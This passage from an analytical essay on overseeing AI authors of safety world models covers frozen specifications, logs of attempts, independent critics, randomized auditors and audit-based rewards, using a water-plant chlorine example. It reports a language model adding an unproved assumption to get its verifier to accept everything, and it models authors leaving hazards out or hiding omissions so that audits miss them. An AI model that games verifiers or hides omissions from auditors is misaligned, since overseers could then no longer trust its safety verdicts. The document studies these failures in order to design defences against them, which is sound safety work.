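Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On a set of functions with 11 confirmed bugs, the system found only seven when they removed the step that reproduces failures in a running program, and only one when they removed the language model's review of whether each failure could really occur. They did not remove the check on callers, so its contribution is unknown.

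The check covers only callers in the available code. If outside programs can also call the function, they may supply fewer than four bytes. The system also does not check whether a new assumption excludes other failures that the model checker has not yet reported, so the protection depends partly on the available code including every caller.

A reviewer of the chlorine model can likewise check whether anything at the plant makes an assumption true. Suppose the author assumes that each day starts with a newly calibrated sensor. If the maintenance schedule calls for calibration every six months, the assumption is false, and the reviewer has found that the model leaves out sensor drift. But if the model never mentions calibration or a sensor, the reviewer has no written assumption to check.

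### Frozen specifications

An author who can revise a specification after it fails a check can remove whatever caused the failure. In their study of training with verifiers, Ma and colleagues prevent this by freezing the specification and auditing every submission for changes to it. The audit ignores formatting changes and also looks for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof.

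The audit result takes priority over the verifier's, so a program that verifies only because its specification has changed scores less than a partial proof of the original specification. A program that uses one of the forbidden commands scores at most −2, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

In one training task, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The language model worked this out and added an unproved assumption, after which the verifier accepted everything. The audit detected the assumption and penalized the submission.

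A frozen specification can still fail to match the world, even though the author can't change it. In a further experiment, the language model had to repair the real software project as well as prove a formal version of the required behavior. Before training, 76.1% of its formal programs verified, and 59.6% of its repairs passed the project's hidden tests. The best results during training were 88.1% and 72.5%. The gap stayed at about 16 percentage points, even though the reward for repairs came from those hidden tests.

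A regulator could likewise fix the chlorine limit and a list of required hazards before an author sees any verdict, but any hazard missing from the list would stay missing.

If no trusted original exists, a developer could save a copy of the author's first draft before running the verifier, so that any later deletion would be easy to find. This would stop an author from narrowing its model through repeated attempts, but it would not stop one that had already learned to leave drift out of first drafts.

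### Incident records and independent models

Incident records can reveal an omission even if nobody has diagnosed the cause. Suppose 400 similar water plants report every month in which they exceed the limit. The narrow model's risk of 0.05% a month implies 2.4 such months a year across all the plants, while a real risk of 0.25% implies 12. If incidents are independent, the probability of a year with 12 under the narrow model is below one in 100,000. Reviewers could conclude from the count that the model is wrong, but not that sensor drift is the reason. Collecting the same evidence from one plant would take centuries, and a new kind of plant has no records at all.

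A second model by an independent author could reveal the omission before the plant opens. If one author's total is 0.05% and the other's is 0.25%, reviewers can compare the components and find that only one model includes drift. If each author has a 30% chance of omitting drift, and their omissions are independent, both models will lack it 9% of the time. Two copies of the same AI system may tend to omit the same things, in which case the chance could be close to 30%. The second model also roughly doubles the cost of modeling.

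In a related software test, Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent and another system, FM-Agent, on the same code from VibeOS. BMC-Agent checks code with a solver, while FM-Agent relies on a language model's reasoning. BMC-Agent found confirmed bugs in 13 functions and FM-Agent in 20, but only four functions were on both lists. BMC-Agent therefore missed 16 of the 29 functions where either system found confirmed bugs.

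A small overlap also suggests that more bugs remain. If the two systems found faulty functions independently, an overlap of four would imply about 13 × 20 / 4 = 65 faulty functions in total. This estimate is probably too high, because the systems specialize in different types of bug, which reduces the overlap. Reviewers could make the same rough calculation with hazards from two independent world models. However, any hazard that both methods are bound to miss would make the estimate too low.

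### Monitoring after deployment

A runtime monitor compares a deployed system with the assumptions behind its safety verdict. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes the need for such monitoring in self-driving cars. Engineers may validate a car for certain levels of visibility, sensor confidence and road quality. Once in use, the car has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold and how any change affects safety. Zou also warns that monitors, simulations and safety arguments may use different definitions of acceptable risk. The article argues for such checks in general but does not test a monitor.

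Whether a monitor at the water plant detects sensor drift depends on what it measures. Suppose the sensor drifts until it reads 20% too low. The controller adds chlorine until the reading returns to its target of 2.0 milligrams per liter, which raises the true concentration to 2.5. A monitor that checks only the reading misses the drift, because the controller keeps the reading on target.

The pump's chlorine use is a better clue, because it is now about 25% higher than the world model predicts for that reading. A monitor that compares actual with predicted use could raise an alarm even if the model's author had never thought of drift. A weekly hand test of the outgoing water would also reveal the error, unless the sensor failed suddenly between tests.

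False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. Muddy water consumes more chlorine, so a storm can look like sensor drift. If the monitor checks once an hour and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the plant has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm a month. Operators who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let more drift go unnoticed.

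An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. By the earlier calculation, the plant meets its safety limit if operators or monitors catch at least 75% of drift events before the chlorine gets too high. Engineers could estimate this rate by miscalibrating sensors on a test rig and counting how often the monitor responds in time. They would have to test each hazard separately, because a monitor of the outgoing water, for example, would never respond to chlorine gas in the pump room.

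## Oversight of the model author

Technical checks catch some faults in a world model after the author submits it, but they don't change what the author gains from passing. An overseer, such as a developer, customer or regulator, can also change which world models the process favors by deciding when the author learns the verdict, which attempts are recorded, who pays the parties involved and what the author's training rewards.

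### Fixing the boundary before the verdict

An overseer can make the author commit to a boundary for its world model before anyone runs the verifier, so that the author doesn't narrow the model after a fail. For the chlorine controller, the commitment would list the parts and people in the model, the time horizon, the starting states, the ways each part can behave and the harms that count. After a fail, the author could still propose a change, but the overseer would see both versions and both verdicts. A revision might be justified if good records show that an operator catches at least 76% of drift events, but deleting the sensor from the model would not be.

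Ma and colleagues tested a related measure on AI by freezing specifications during training, but someone else had supplied them. The evidence about authors who commit to their own plans comes from scientific research. In preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data, so that they cannot later pick whichever ones turn out well. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers keep to the plan.

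In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. The ordinary articles were a random sample of 152 that used a phrase about testing a hypothesis (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023, *Preregistration in practice*). Scheel and colleagues did not match the two groups by journal or topic. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, and counted every hypothesis. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% in an ordinary article.

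The gap is smaller in the closer comparison but still large. However, studies were not randomly assigned to a format in either comparison. Careful researchers may prefer registered reports, and some may save their riskiest hypotheses for that format because the journal will publish the study whatever the results.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result used to judge a treatment. Only two of the 25 later trials (8%) did. Researchers had publicly registered the primary outcome in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

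Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the primary outcome, they might have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the earlier rate.

The registered trials in this sample are exactly the later ones, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of date, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. By the time of the later trials, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute was more directly involved in running the trials. The outcomes measured had also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes concerned an indirect measure, such as blood pressure or artery width, while most later trials counted illness or deaths. That change cannot explain the decline, because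 among the trials that counted illness or deaths, about half of the early ones succeeded, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

Two other comparisons found no effect. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones, possibly because companies registered the trials they expected to go well. A company that could choose which of its water plants needed an advance commitment might do the same, so the rule would have to cover every plant.

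In psychology, van den Akker and colleagues paired 193 preregistered studies with similar ordinary ones, leaving out registered reports. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The counting methods may have hidden a difference, because the researchers counted nearly every test in the results sections of ordinary studies, including minor ones. Earlier comparisons that focused on a study's main hypothesis found positive results in 79% to 96% of ordinary articles.

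If preregistration alone really does little, that may be because it leaves the reward unchanged. Researchers who preregister a study still need an attractive result to impress journal editors, but those who submit a registered report don't, because the journal accepts it before the results are known. The heart trials fit this explanation, since nearly all trials of that size are published whatever their results. Fixing the boundary of a world model may therefore achieve little if its author is still rewarded only for passing. The closest equivalent of a registered report would be to accept the world model and reward its author based on what the model covers, before anyone runs the verifier. The verifier's verdict would then no longer give narrow models an advantage in training.

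If the author is rewarded before the verdict, and its reward doesn't depend on that verdict, it also gains nothing by predicting the verdict and committing to a narrow boundary from the start. A scientist can't know the data in advance, but an AI author that has seen thousands of verdicts in training may be able to predict the next one, because a verdict follows from the world model, the specification and the controller.

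In another respect, AI authors are easier to oversee. O'Mahony notes that researchers often depart from preregistered plans and that usually nobody holds them to account. Software can compare every submitted world model with the committed boundary, as long as the commitment is precise. A world model could meet a commitment to "include sensor faults" with a sensor that drifts all day and resets every midnight. Advance review doesn't guarantee precision. O'Mahony expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in registered reports, where reviewers examine them in advance, than in ordinary articles, but found no significant difference.

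### Recording every attempt

Suppose that 5% of the world models an author might write would let an unsafe controller pass the safety check. If the author writes 20 models independently, the chance that at least one lets the controller pass is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), up from 5% for a single model. The company can then submit a model that let the controller pass and discard the other drafts.

What an overseer should conclude from a pass depends on how many attempts came before it. Suppose also that a safe controller passes 60% of the time, that half of all controllers are safe and that the author stops at the first pass. A first pass on attempt *n* is then

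12 × (0.40 / 0.95)ⁿ⁻¹

times as likely for a safe controller as for an unsafe one. The 12 is 60% divided by 5%. Each earlier failure multiplies the ratio by 0.42, because safe controllers fail 40% of the time and unsafe ones 95% of the time.

| What the overseer knows | Probability that the controller is safe |
|---|---|
| It passed on the first attempt | 92% |
| It first passed on the second attempt | 83% |
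| It first passed on the third attempt | 68% |
| It first passed on the fourth attempt | 47% |
| It first passed on the tenth attempt | 0.5% |
| It passed, and the author may have made up to 20 attempts | 61% |

The last row describes an overseer without a log, for whom a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 61%. An overseer who wrongly assumed the author had made a single attempt would put it at 92%.

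With a log, an overseer can also require the author to complete all 20 attempts and then count the passes. A safe controller would pass 12 times on average and an unsafe one once. If the overseer required at least six passes, it would accept about one in 3,000 unsafe controllers and reject about one in 600 safe ones.

These figures assume the attempts are independent. If the author leaves sensor drift out of every draft, an unsafe plant could pass 20 times out of 20, and the log would make the result look strongly supported. A count of passes can also mislead when the drafts differ. If the plant fails in one draft that includes drift at a rate the maintenance records support, that failure matters more than 19 passes from drafts without drift.

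Reviewers may learn more from what the failed drafts contain than from how many there were. If the third draft included drift and the eleventh did not, a reviewer would find in the log a hazard that the submitted model omits.

A log is useful only if it is complete, and an author that keeps its own log can leave out failures. It is safer for the overseer to run the only copy of the verifier and save every world model submitted to it. Storage should not be an obstacle, because Claude called the verifier only about five times per issue in the study of software specifications. But the log can still miss attempts if the author runs a similar program elsewhere or predicts the verifier's verdicts in its own reasoning.

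The log must also include projects that the company abandons. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about two-thirds of the published ones would be. A public register of trials lets readers count the unpublished ones.

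The case for logging AI authors' attempts rests on this analogy and the arithmetic above. A log of one project also misses the largest search, which happens in training, where the author may have tried thousands of world models. Developers would also have to save samples from training, with their verdicts, to see whether the author's boundaries had narrowed before the project began.

### Separating the roles

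A company that wants its water plant certified has little reason to keep an accurate log or set a wide boundary. Other industries have the same problem with auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit regular pollution audits, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years at all 473 eligible factories in two regions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

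Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Audits often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors skipped some. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

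False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest auditors can't explain the improvement. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

An overseer could assign AI authors to projects at random and pay for their work from a common fund. Companies then couldn't choose the author whose world models pass most often. This would remove one source of selection, but it wouldn't change what the author had learned in training.

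The auditors in Gujarat measured pollutants that the regulator had already listed, and the agency repeated those measurements at the same places. The experiment is therefore good evidence about honest reporting on listed pollutants, but it did not test whether auditors would look for hazards outside the list. For world models, a separate critic could look for missing hazards. A regulator or panel of engineers would set the model's boundary, an AI author would write the model, and the critic would earn a reward for each relevant omission it found.

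An omission is relevant if adding the missing hazard, with evidence for its size, could change the verdict. A critic with the plant's maintenance records could add sensor drift to the narrow chlorine model and turn its pass into a fail. The critic would get no reward for pointing out that the model ignores the color of the tank.

Ammann makes a related proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Narrow AI systems would generate counterexamples and surprising consequences from a draft specification to help human experts notice gaps, and people would still be able to audit the result. Experiments on AI authors have tested only part of this proposal. The testers in *Agent2World* and the judge in *FormaRL* were separate from the author, but they compared its work with a description and received no reward for finding hazards that the description left out.

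A critic with too much power can make every plant fail the safety check. After pump faults and control errors are counted, the chlorine controller's risk limit leaves 0.05% a month for other hazards. If a critic names ten speculative hazards, and the author has to show that together they fit within this margin, each can add an average of only 0.005%. By a common statistical rule, *n* months of operation without an event support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the monthly risk, with 95% confidence. For each hazard, the author would therefore need 60,000 plant-months without an incident, or more than 12 years of records from 400 similar plants, which no new type of plant could have.

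If the critic has to document every hazard instead, more plants can pass, but the model leaves out hazards that nobody has observed yet. An overseer has to choose one of these rules or set a burden of proof between them, and the right choice depends on how bad an accident would be. To guard against a boundary that is too wide, the overseer can test it on plants with long safe records. If most of them fail, either the boundary includes too much or the hazard estimates are too cautious.

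Separate roles also help less when similar AI systems fill them. In the theory's worked example, narrow models lose their advantage if reviewers reject 75% of those that pass. Two independent critics who each find half of the omissions would together find 75%. If both are copies of one system and miss the same omissions, they find only 50%, and narrow models still succeed twice as often as wide ones (30% compared with 15%). Rewarding a critic can make it search harder, but doesn't give it knowledge of a hazard that appears in neither its training nor its documents. An engineer who has run a water plant would probably add more to the review than a second copy of the same system.

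### Audit results in the author's reward

A developer can use a critic's findings only to reject bad world models, or can also use them to train the author. The argument for training on them is that, without this feedback, the reward for passing safety checks pushes the author to leave hazards out and nothing in training counteracts that push.

Even occasional audits can provide a strong signal. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, auditors examine a random 20% of the models that pass, and they find the omission in 80% of the narrow ones they examine. Each narrow model that passes then has a 16% chance of detection. If detection costs the author a penalty *L*, and narrow and wide models pass 60% and 15% of the time as before, their average rewards are equal when

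0.60 × (1 − 0.16*L*) = 0.15

which gives *L* ≈ 4.7. A penalty of about five times the reward for a pass would therefore be enough to make these omissions unprofitable.

The same penalty favors omissions that auditors tend to miss. Suppose a few narrow models hide their omissions better, for instance with a daily sensor reset in an obscure file, and an audit finds the omission only 5% of the time. Their average reward is 0.57, almost four times that of either wide models or ordinary narrow ones. If each type's share grows in proportion to its average reward, models with well-hidden omissions would go from one in 10,000 to a majority in seven rounds. The developer would see audits find fewer and fewer omissions.

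A trained author does not necessarily learn to fool its judge. The one in *FormaRL* showed no sign of doing so, though longer training might have given it more opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

Duflo and colleagues also found non-randomized evidence that tying auditors' pay to accuracy in the second year improved their reports. An auditor in Gujarat could not influence the second reading, because an independent agency took it at the factory. A judge that only reads the author's text and explanations is easier to influence. Rewards based on audits are therefore safer when the audits rely on evidence that the author did not write, such as maintenance records or a sensor test at the plant.

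Leaving audits out of the reward would keep them reliable as a measure, but the author would still be under pressure to write narrow models. A better compromise is probably to use some audits in training and keep others, with different auditors and methods, purely for measurement. Duflo and colleagues did something similar when they repeated readings at factories under the old system without using the results to monitor or reward the auditors. If the training audits find omissions in 2% of an author's models and the separate audits find them in 30%, the author has learned to satisfy only the kind of audit used in training.

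The separate audits lose some of their value when a developer uses them to choose between authors. Suppose a developer trains 20 authors, each of which omits a relevant hazard from 30% of its models, and checks 50 models from each. By chance alone, the best-looking author would typically appear to omit a hazard from only about 18% of its models. The developer would need to audit new models from that author to learn that it was no better than the rest.
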